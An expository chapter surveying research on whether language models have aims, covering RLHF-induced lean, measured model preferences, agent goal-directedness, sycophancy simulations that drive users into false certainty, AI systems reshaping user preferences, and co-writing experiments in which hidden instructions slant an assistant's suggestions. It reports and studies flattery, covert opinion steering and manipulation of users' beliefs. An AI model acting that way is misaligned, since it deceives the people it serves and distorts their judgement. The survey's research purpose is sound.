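Whether any of this amounts to an aim depends on what counts as an aim. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects and it had a chance to learn this.

In their example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent, and ice makes the mouse slip the opposite way a quarter of the time, so setting off to the right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the ice made the mouse slip the wrong way nine times in ten, a mouse that had learned this would set off left to land on the right. A rock that happens to fit and block a pipe fails the test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

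If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will carry on as before, so the thermostat on its own fails the test for an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards for the results of its actions. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained system once it has stopped learning.

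A base model is trained on human text, and the effects of its outputs play no part in that training, so different effects would not have produced a different model. One can also tell the running model about a change in effects. Suppose a document introduces a shopkeeper who opposes closing the street and is writing to a council that always does the opposite of what shopkeepers ask. A good predictor will have the shopkeeper write in favour of closure. The shopkeeper meets the criterion by adapting the letter to its expected effect, but the model would continue a letter from the shopkeeper's opponent just as readily.

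### How approval adds a direction

Assistant training changes the answer because it rewards outputs for what they lead to. Developers who train on approval usually score a whole reply, so training can make an opening sentence more likely because of the ending it tends to produce. If the raters had approved of different replies, training would have produced a different assistant. The training process therefore has an aim by Kenton and colleagues' criterion, even if the assistant it produces acts only from habit.

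The standard mathematical treatment shows how this gives a model a lean and narrows its variety at once. Training seeks high average reward while penalising distance from the original model. The ideal compromise gives reply y the probability

new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take the essay prompt for which 70 per cent of the base model's continuations favour closure. The figures below assume that raters reward those continuations slightly more than the ones that oppose it.

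| Extra reward for favouring closure | Continuations that favour closure | Chance that an opponent finds a usable one among five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 83% |
| β | 86% | 52% |
| 2β | 95% | 25% |

This result can occur without anyone intending it. The raters might have had no opinion about traffic and liked the essays about the primary school because those essays were more vivid.

An assistant plays the same character for every user, so its slants recur across users, whereas those of a base model's many characters can partly cancel out. On his blog, Willison (2024) quotes a researcher who complained that the models rehashed accepted belief whenever he explored something slightly against it. This is one user's impression, but a stable, widely approved character would have this kind of lean.

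Training on human approval can also produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If raters score agreement highly, training reinforces it. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that this kind of training encourages models to represent what their users think and expect, which an assistant would need to do to agree with different people.

The two-way test would miss sycophancy, because a sycophantic model pulls towards the user's own opinion. Supporters and opponents of closure would each get essays that matched their view, whichever sycophantic model they used, so the scores would suggest perfect human steering. But writers would lose out if they wanted to know something, such as whether the traffic figures support closure, because the model would answer "yes" or "no" according to the opinion they had already revealed.

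The ratings themselves may be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 people rated differently worded versions of equivalent prompts on a 100-point scale, and the ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points. The survey used only two pairs of prompts, and only one pair showed a statistically significant shift, so it doesn't establish how common such effects are. Where they occur in training data, the reward partly reflects wording.

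### Preferences that researchers have measured

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two described states of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer and swapping the order of the options. It then fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices, which gives every outcome a utility plus random noise. Under this model, two outcomes with equal utility are each chosen half the time. If their utilities differ by one standard deviation of the combined noise, the outcome with the higher utility is chosen 84 per cent of the time. Preferences are coherent here if one set of utilities also predicts choices left out of the fitting.

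The study covered 23 models and 500 outcomes, according to the summary in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026). Larger models were more coherent, and models from different families had increasingly similar utilities. The results held across translation into seven languages and changes of phrasing. An earlier comparison, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024), found that most models were uncertain in ambiguous moral cases, but a few large proprietary ones shared a set of clear preferences. The two-way test would miss a preference that both of its models share.

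Trhlik and colleagues suspected that these checks had varied the wording of the question but not the situation in which a model answers it. They had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, and also with no setting, and collected more than 1.2 million choices. In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual. The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and trait, and the choices differed reliably in 37 per cent of those 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and the small Llama-3.1-8B the least, so greater capability did not bring steadier preferences.

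In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, the broad order of preference between categories stayed the same, but the order within subjective categories changed. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life elsewhere, also changed between settings, by a median factor of 2.47.

Relative to its own average, each of the five models favoured the Global South more in video-blog scripts and the Global North more when the question came without a setting. A writer who picks a genre for other reasons therefore also picks a slant without noticing. An audit that uses only questions without a setting will miss this, so finding out which way an assistant leans in school essays requires testing it on school essays.

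The length of an answer has a similar effect. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values that five small models expressed in short tests with those in their long answers, and found only a weak correlation. Different kinds of long answer correlated just as weakly with each other. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises other work which found that how consistent a model's values look depends strongly on how the question is asked, and that a model's stated values often don't match its choices.

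This criticism counts against the idea that each model has the same preferences in every context. It is less reassuring for writers, because a preference that appears only in video-blog scripts still affects everyone who writes them with the model.

### Whether the preferences direct the work

If these rankings were aims, a model should write better when good work brings about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven assistant models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences over religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, so the preferences were coherent in Mazeika and colleagues' sense.

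Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese. The prompts described a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the stakes. The researchers ran the same comparison with other changes to the prompt.

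| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome in place of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| "World-class" in place of "skilled" in describing the model's role | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| An added appeal to do well because the competition is important | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| A harmful cause in place of no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

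The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them, which shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement. So the models can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones they rank highest.

The results for harmful causes complicate this conclusion. The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. Their work may therefore depend on some of the effects that a prompt describes, as Kenton and colleagues' criterion requires. The drop in quality could also be a trained reaction to harmful-sounding text, regardless of what the money would do. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the harmful words but having bad work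 fund the harmful cause. A model whose work depends on the described effects would then write well.

Zhou and Ackerman measured writing quality, but a preference can show in other ways. A model could write equally well for every sponsor and still favour one country in each essay. Their result makes it less likely that these assistants pursue their measured preferences as goals, but it doesn't rule out bias in what they write.

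### An aim and a bias in the same agent

The criterion is easier to apply to an agent, because an agent takes actions and then observes their effects. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes to a goal square, one step at a time. They rotated the mazes, mirrored them, or swapped the start and the goal. The same move then had a different effect, so an agent that had merely learned to go right and down would have failed more often. The model's performance did not change significantly, so in this simple setting it followed the goal it had been given.

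The researchers also placed a key in the mazes. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent collected it every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still collected it in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps went towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, the agent collected the useless key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical maze without the key.

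The person who set the task chose the goal, but the tendency to pursue keys came from the model, probably because many texts about mazes treat keys as things to collect. If that person read only the final result, they might never notice the detours. A detour in a maze adds a few steps, but in research the route determines which evidence an agent finds.

Agents can also pursue a given goal half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far a model uses its abilities for a task:

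goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17.5 cm, and it builds 17 cm. It gained 2 cm over chance out of a possible 2.5, so its score is 0.8. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they measured the blocks too few times. They estimated a block's height reasonably well as a separate task, but much worse as one step in a larger one. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Newer agents may score higher, but the measure identifies a kind of influence that involves no rival goal, in which the agent stops looking early and the person decides based on what it found.

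### Why a bias can be enough

A *bias*, unlike an aim, is a regular slant in a system's outputs that doesn't adjust to bring about a particular result. In a study from UCL's Causal Cognition Lab, reported by 404 Media, four older models tended to answer "no" to yes-or-no moral questions. Such a model answers "no" when asked whether to leave a meeting to help someone, and also when asked whether to stay in the meeting instead of helping. The two answers recommend opposite actions, so they serve no consistent end. But someone who asks only one of the questions gets advice that depends on which one they asked.

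The difference between a bias and an aim matters when the writer pushes back. In another example with assumed numbers, two systems each start by moving an essay half a point per paragraph towards closure, and an opponent's choices move it one point per paragraph the other way.

The biased system's push stays at half a point, and the essay moves half a point per paragraph against closure, reaching −10 after twenty paragraphs and −50 after a hundred. The second system has a target of +10 and moves the essay 5 per cent of the remaining distance towards it with each paragraph, so it pushes harder the further the opponent takes the essay from the target. The essay is at −6.4 after twenty paragraphs and −9.9 after a hundred. It never gets past −10, where the two pushes are equal.

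The two systems are hard to tell apart over a few paragraphs, and a writer who never resists will end up favouring closure with either. The writer makes every choice in both cases. The sole-steering argument rules out only the second system, but the first may harm a short essay as much.

A base model should respond to resistance in a third way. *Cyborgism* describes an agent's preferences as attractors that resist attempts to lead it elsewhere, whereas a small change to a simulator's text can send it somewhere quite different. After a few paragraphs that avoid closure, a base model will tend to keep avoiding it, which makes the writer's work easier. A writer can therefore test for a suspected lean by writing several paragraphs against it, letting the model continue alone, and seeing whether the text returns to it.

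Even if the assistant returned to a balanced tone, that would not prove it had an aim. It may do so out of trained habit, much as a thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature. Under Kenton and colleagues' criterion, one would also have to change what the balanced tone achieves and see whether the assistant gives it up.

### The company behind the model

If a frozen assistant resembles a thermostat, the aims may belong to the people who set it, usually the developer and an *operator*. The developer trains the model. The operator, which may be another company, builds a product on it and adds standing instructions that users often cannot see.

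*Cyborgism* interprets OpenAI's training as a way to keep the model on task, prevent obvious mistakes and stop controversial content, and attributes these aims to the company's need to avoid disastrous headlines. That is a critic's interpretation of the company's motives. The aims are mostly reasonable, and many users share them. But they are still the company's aims, and because of them the assistant may soften a polemic that a user wants to be one-sided.

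Operators have an even simpler method, since they can change the instructions without retraining the model. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, changing "skilled" to "world-class" in the ordinary prompt affected which text the judges preferred. They did not study commercial instructions. But if one adjective can alter the quality of an essay, the diet-pill seller whom metasemi imagined could probably get the model to write better arguments for the pills than against them. The customer could reject any sentence but would still be choosing from options the seller had arranged.

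A model's lean does not by itself show that its developer intended it. Zhou and Ackerman note that models' measured preferences often include some that their trainers did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. One also cannot infer the lean from the developer's home country. Trhlik and colleagues found that a French, a Chinese and an American model all favoured the Global South on the subjective questions.

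A company also meets Kenton and colleagues' criterion if it records which replies keep people using its product and retrains the model accordingly, because it would build a different model if people reacted differently. This is true even though each version it releases has fixed weights. To measure the company's influence, one would keep the user's aim and the model the same and change only the training or the instructions. Developers and operators can run that comparison, but most users can't because they never get to use the same model without the instructions.

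## Models of how the loop changes the person

The writer of the high-street essay made every choice, but the early paragraphs may have produced the opinion that guided the later ones. If so, the writer was in control throughout, but the opinion they were arguing for came from the session.

The key question is whether the loop would have made the writer just as sure of a false answer. Several groups have studied this with mathematical models, which can show which conditions are enough to produce false certainty but not how often it happens.

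### A rational user and a flattering bot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who never makes a mistake in reasoning. The user revises every belief by Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence. Their example is vaccine safety, but the high street works as well. Suppose a writer wants to know whether closing the street would help or hurt the shops, and that in fact it would help them. Each round of conversation has four steps:

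1. The writer states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief. Someone who thinks "hurt" is 60 per cent likely says "hurt" 60 per cent of the time.
2. The bot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as reports on shop takings in two other towns. If closures help shops, each report is good news with probability 3/5. If closures hurt them, the probability is 2/5.
3. The bot mentions one report. An *impartial* reply picks one of the two at random and describes it truthfully. A *sycophantic* reply gives whichever news most strengthens the opinion the writer has just stated, whether or not it is true.
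4. The writer updates their belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that any one reply is sycophantic. In the basic version of the model, the user assumes that all replies are impartial. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Every user started at 50 per cent confidence in the false answer. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever a user's confidence in it reached 99 per cent.

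### One update by hand

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. The writer begins with odds of 1 to 1 that closure would hurt the shops. The bot then mentions a bad report. Such a report has probability 3/5 if closure hurts the shops and 2/5 if it helps them, so it is 1.5 times as likely if closure hurts them. The odds rise to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. A second bad report raises them to 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent.

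A good report divides the odds by 1.5, so only the surplus of bad reports over good ones matters. Reaching 99 per cent confidence requires odds of 99 to 1. A surplus of eleven gives odds of 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, which is just short. A surplus of twelve gives about 130 to 1, or 99.2 per cent.

With an impartial bot, good reports are more common than bad ones, so the chance of a person ever receiving twelve more bad reports than good ones is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent, however long the conversation lasts.

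If every reply is sycophantic, each round multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of whatever the writer has just said. A writer who says "hurt" once has a 60 per cent chance of saying it again, and a 69 per cent chance after saying it twice. These replies carry no information about other towns. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, half the users became certain of the false answer, and they write that the outcome follows the opinion the user first expressed. With these settings, the writer ends up with that first opinion about 74 per cent of the time, so an early remark has a large effect, but later ones can still reverse it.

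### What made the spirals more or less common

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to limit the bot to true facts, though it could still choose which to mention. The other was to tell the user that the bot might flatter them. A user told this doesn't know π, so they infer from the replies both how sycophantic the bot is and whether closure helps the shops.

| Sycophantic replies | User | Sycophancy rates at which spirals were more common than with an impartial bot |
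|---|---|---|
| May be false | Assumes the bot is impartial | Every rate tested from 10% up |
| Always true | Assumes the bot is impartial | From 10% up |
| May be false | Knows the bot may flatter | 10% to 50% |
| Always true | Knows the bot may flatter | From 20% up |

To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also simulated a bot that made up reports at random. It misled users too, but among those who assumed the bot was impartial, it did so less often than the sycophantic bot at every rate. A direct calculation gives false certainty in about 23 per cent of conversations when every reply is a random invention, compared with 50 per cent when every reply is flattery. The random bot misleads less because its errors partly cancel out, while flattery pushes users further in the direction they already lean.

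The bot has no goal of convincing the user of either answer, and would have supported "help" just as readily if the writer had said that. The leaning assistants discussed earlier, by contrast, push most of their users the same way. An audit that averaged over many users of the fully sycophantic bot would find no lean, because half would be certain of one answer and half of the other. One commenter on *Cyborgism* had worried that a goal could emerge from the combination that neither part has. Here a shared direction emerges from a user who only wants the truth and a bot that only agrees.

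### How true statements can mislead

Arithmetic with the same settings shows why truthfulness helps but isn't enough. A writer who is already almost sure that closure hurts shops says so in nearly every round. If one step means multiplying or dividing the writer's odds by 1.5, an impartial reply moves the writer an average of 0.2 steps towards the truth, because good reports outnumber bad ones by 60 to 40. A sycophantic reply, if it is allowed to be false, moves the writer one step away from the truth. The two effects balance when one reply in six (about 17 per cent) is sycophantic. Above that rate, the writer tends to become more and more sure of the falsehood.

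A truthful flatterer can mention a bad report only if at least one of the two is bad, which happens 64 per cent of the time. Its replies therefore move the writer an average of 0.28 steps away from the truth, and the balance point rises to 42 per cent. For comparison, Chandra and colleagues cite estimates that 50 to 70 per cent of frontier models' replies were sycophantic in 2025, though those tests did not measure the selective use of evidence that the simulation assumes.

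The truthful bot becomes more dangerous when it has more facts to choose from. If it looked at five reports each round instead of two, it would find at least one bad report 92 per cent of the time. A sycophantic bot gains control from having more true facts, just as a person on Loom does from having more continuations.

### How much a warning helps

Informed users did learn, on average, how sycophantic their bot was. If it flattered them nearly all the time, they discounted what it told them and their belief stayed close to 50 per cent. Bots that flattered only some of the time were riskier, because their replies were informative enough to be worth believing. Spirals became less common again at flattery rates of 60 per cent and above. Among informed users, a flattering bot that told only the truth did more harm than one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder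 to detect statistically when it relies on selected truths than when it relies on invented claims.

The remaining risk is small, however. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the charts for informed users run only to 1.5 per cent, while those for uninformed users run to 60 per cent. Probability theory explains much of this gap. If a user has a correct model of how the bot behaves, the chance that the evidence ever favours a falsehood by 99 to 1 is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates the user considers possible. The chance can be higher at particular rates, as the simulation found.

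The term "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title therefore covers two very different users. Both reason perfectly, but the one facing the large risk starts from a false assumption about the bot. In response to the point about small risks, Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who observed that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people.

They also treat the ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This doesn't quite follow, because a stubborn person who gives little weight to anything a chatbot says reasons worse than the ideal user but would be harder to mislead in this way.

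### Growing certainty with no progress

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a less extreme bot. It gives the user an example of what one would expect to see if the user's stated guess were true, rather than searching for the most flattering evidence. The user treats the example as independent evidence about the world.

With the reports from other towns, a writer who thinks "hurt" is 60 per cent likely will say "hurt" six times in ten. The bot then gives bad news with probability 3/5 if the writer said "hurt" and 2/5 if the writer said "help", so the writer gets bad news 52 per cent of the time. Bad news raises the writer's belief in "hurt" to 69.2 per cent, while good news lowers it to 50. The average of the two new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60 per cent.

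In general, across a population of such users, the average belief doesn't move, but each user becomes surer of one answer or the other. A survey that compared average opinion before and after people used the bot would not detect this. To detect it, the survey would have to compare each person's confidence with their accuracy.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and the chatbot GPT-5.1-Chat showed them more sequences. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

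| How the chatbot supplied sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instruction, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might be shown 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Like the truthful flatterer in the simulation, the chatbot misled people through its selection of valid examples.

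However, the task took about five minutes, and nobody had a stake in the answer. Of the people who saw random sequences, 16 per cent left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot was told to confirm. The dropouts may have distorted the confidence figures somewhat, but they could hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

Both models treat each reply as a reaction to the user's latest statement, but real chatbots also respond to their own earlier messages. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking to fit a model in which the person and the chatbot influence each other. This model explained the logs much better than one in which the human was the main driver. Over time, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later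 ones, much as the early paragraphs of the high-street essay shaped the later ones.

These logs came from people who had already run into trouble, so they can't show how common such loops are. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, found that contemporary chatbots still behave in ways characteristic of those spirals.

### When the aim changes too

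A changed aim can't be checked against the facts the way a belief about a shop's takings can. The claim that the human alone steers also assumes that the human has one set of preferences to steer by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to serve, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

In their example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates each showing at −100. Once converted, he would rate each one at +100. Assume that leaving him alone scores zero, and that the system shows him conspiracy theories once a day for ten days.

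| Whose ratings count | Total over ten days |
|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −1,000 |
| Bob's preferences on each day | +800 |
| Bob's preferences at the end | +1,000 |

Whether the system did what Bob wanted depends on whether we use his preferences from before or after he came to believe conspiracy theories. The usual mathematics of AI training scores each action with a fixed function R. Carroll and colleagues instead use R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his original self would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while his converted self would always want to see them.

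They compare eight possible objectives for an AI system. The most important ones for steering are these:

| Preferences the system should serve | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at the start | Ignores later changes of mind, including good ones |
| The person's at each moment | Can reward turning the person into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Approves of any change that the person comes to endorse |
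| Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improvements that only the AI could bring about |
| One "correct" set, such as those the person would hold on reflection | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| All those the person could come to have, with none served worse than if the AI did nothing | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Serving a person's original preferences is less safe than it sounds, because it can still give an AI system a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and he then finds that he hates the life. By his original standards, the assistant should keep him working as a poet. Similarly, if someone is already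 a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, serving them means keeping him one.

Judging an AI by the person's final preferences has the opposite fault, because the AI can do well by persuading the person to change them. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human approval resembles this objective. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so a reply can score well by winning them over with flattery or an authoritative tone.

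Reflective preferences are what a person would want with fuller information and clearer thinking. They come closest to what most people mean by someone's real aims, but nobody can observe them, and a system that acts on a guess about them replaces the user's judgement with its designers'. Derek's case applies here too, since changing the person might be the best way to satisfy even the correct set of preferences.

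Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. A system that optimizes only for the next moment has no incentive to plan a slow conversion like Bob's, but it may offer clickbait, which gets attention now and loses the user's trust later. A system that optimizes over a long enough period would avoid the clickbait but might pursue a conversion like Bob's.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same ratings can fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. Suppose that Bob at first dislikes practising the piano and later loves it. His ratings could be the same as in the previous example, yet many people would be glad that a teacher had persisted. We therefore can't tell from the ratings alone which changes are legitimate. We also need to know how the change came about, for instance whether the person saw the reasons against it and could have turned back.

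For the high-street essayist, the fourth row of the table is the easiest to measure. Comparison with a group that writes without a model would show how far the model had changed people's aims, though not whether the change was an improvement.

### One model and many users

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) extend the loop from one person to a population. They suggest that if models and people keep learning from each other, as in Kulveit's loop, the population could settle on beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift. They also work out the conditions under which this would happen.

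In their model, every user measures some unknown quantity and also listens to one AI adviser, which has formed its view from all the users' views. The users treat the adviser as an independent source. Part of what it tells them is their own earlier opinion, however, so they count the same evidence twice. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the adviser gives to each user's view, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the adviser's. On every round trip, confidence that has already entered the loop comes back multiplied by

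(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, this factor is 0.25, so the echo fades and the users converge on the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, so the echo grows faster than new measurements arrive and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. The threshold is 1, which 100 users reach when both weights are 0.1. Larger populations are not necessarily worse off, because people tend to give less weight to each person in a larger group. The theorem also shows only that the group's estimate will never settle on the true value, so the error could be small.

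Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real use is mixed. In about 840,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to narrow after switches to new model versions. Over the whole period, though, that range narrowed among users of GPT-4 and widened among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers call the results early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the range narrowed after the switches. They also ran a simulation in which 100 users converged on extreme opinions, but a language model played every user and was told how far to trust the adviser.

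### What the models leave out

According to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, the biggest caveat about Chandra and colleagues' simulation is that it is far from real conditions. It reduces complex beliefs to one yes-or-no question and assumes an idealised user who learns about the world only through the bot.

Outside evidence would make a large difference. In the earlier example, the writer is almost sure that closure hurts shops. If half of the bot's replies are sycophantic and may be false, each reply moves the writer 0.4 steps away from the truth on average. An honest outside report moves them 0.2 steps back, so two reports per reply would cancel the drift. If the bot could state only truths, one report for every five replies would be enough. These figures assume that the writer doesn't choose outside sources because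 they agree with the writer's view, though people often do.

Friends can do more than add a report. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) notes that friends, relatives and clinicians may bring in other perspectives, friction or doubt, whereas a chatbot tends to adapt to the user's tone and way of seeing things. The paper also criticises accounts of this kind for concentrating on beliefs. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits the excessive time people in these spirals often spend with the chatbot and their withdrawal from others. Withdrawal would cut them off from people who might have interrupted the loop.

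Breaks have no effect in the simulation because its users forget nothing and come back as confident as they left. Mehta and colleagues' model lets influences fade, so a break could matter there. A break might also give someone time to look up the takings in another town.

The simulated user also never tests the bot. A writer could do so by arguing that closure would help in one round and hurt in the next, whatever they believed. A bot that flattered every time and was free to lie would confirm both claims, so the two updates would cancel and the writer would stay at 50 per cent. A truthful flatterer would report good news 84 per cent of the time when the writer said "help" and 36 per cent of the time when the writer said "hurt". The average is 60 per cent, the same as from an impartial bot, so the writer would gradually learn the truth without having to work out how sycophantic the bot was.

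People seldom look for evidence against their own guess unprompted. Batista and Griffiths recount that in the original version of the 2-4-6 puzzle, participants overwhelmingly proposed sequences that fitted their guess. Suspecting a chatbot of flattery may not be enough to change this habit. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users whose delusions were reported in the news, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery, but their delusions kept getting worse. Some participants in other studies noticed the flattery and welcomed it.

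## Experiments on writing with an AI assistant

Experiments can show whether writing with a model changes people's minds. In the clearest of these, researchers randomly assigned writers to assistants with different slants, then compared the writers' texts and later opinions.

### Two assistants with opposite opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in a mock Reddit discussion of whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant whose suggestions supported either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad. A suggested continuation appeared in grey about a second and a half after the writer paused. The writer could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

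The researchers slanted the model's suggestions with instructions that the writers couldn't see. At first they put a single instruction before the writer's text, but when someone argued firmly for the other side, the model continued that argument instead. They therefore added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, so that writers faced the slant again at every pause, even if they had been writing against it. Any company that builds a writing tool on someone else's model could use the same method.

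A separate group of 500 judges labelled the sentences in the finished posts. In the unaided posts, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 per cent that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical one 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) also describes participants as twice as likely to agree with the assistant. The 2.04 and 2.0 are probably odds ratios, because they come from a logistic regression. If so, favourable sentences rose from 28 to about 44 per cent with the favourable assistant, and critical sentences from 38 to about 55 per cent with the critical one, which are large increases but less than a doubling.

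The researchers also scored each favourable sentence as 1, each critical one as −1 and the rest as 0. Each assistant moved the average post about 0.29, or half a standard deviation, towards its side. Haste explains only part of this shift, which was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and about 25 per cent jointly with the model, and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from it. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that the model's words could account for most of the shift in the posts. Of the suggestions judges examined, 86 per cent of the whole sentences and 62 per cent of the sentence completions took the intended side. If the accepted suggestions were equally one-sided, and replaced sentences like those in the unaided posts, they would move the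 average by about 0.2 to 0.3.

Later in the session, participants answered a survey question about whether social media was good for society, and accepted words can't directly explain those answers. Of those who had written unaided, 35 per cent said yes, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, less than half as far as the texts did.

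Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed them to it. Afterward, they asked participants what they had believed before the task, and found that the assistant had slightly affected these recollections too. Writers who rely on memory may therefore underestimate how much their opinions changed.

### Who noticed

The researchers used these recollections to estimate whether each writer had agreed with the assistant from the start.

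| | Assistant shared the writer's view | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Said that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

Among writers whose view the assistant opposed, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only 15 per cent thought it lacked knowledge or expertise. The second row is more surprising. The people who already agreed with the assistant were the most likely to say it had influenced them, although they had the least room to move towards its view. They also accepted more of its suggestions, so they may have been reporting how much they used it.

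The whole result is unlikely to come from participants adjusting their answers to please the researchers, because only about 14 per cent guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

The experiment provides half of the two-way test. Random assignment gave each group much the same mix of aims, yet the two assisted groups' posts differed by about 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to nearly 3 points on the 0-to-10 scale used earlier for the high-street essays. The experiment doesn't provide the other half, because nobody told participants which side to take. But people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant, so their own views still affected the result.

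### A larger test on political questions

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on a total of 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the social media study, so this is not an independent replication.

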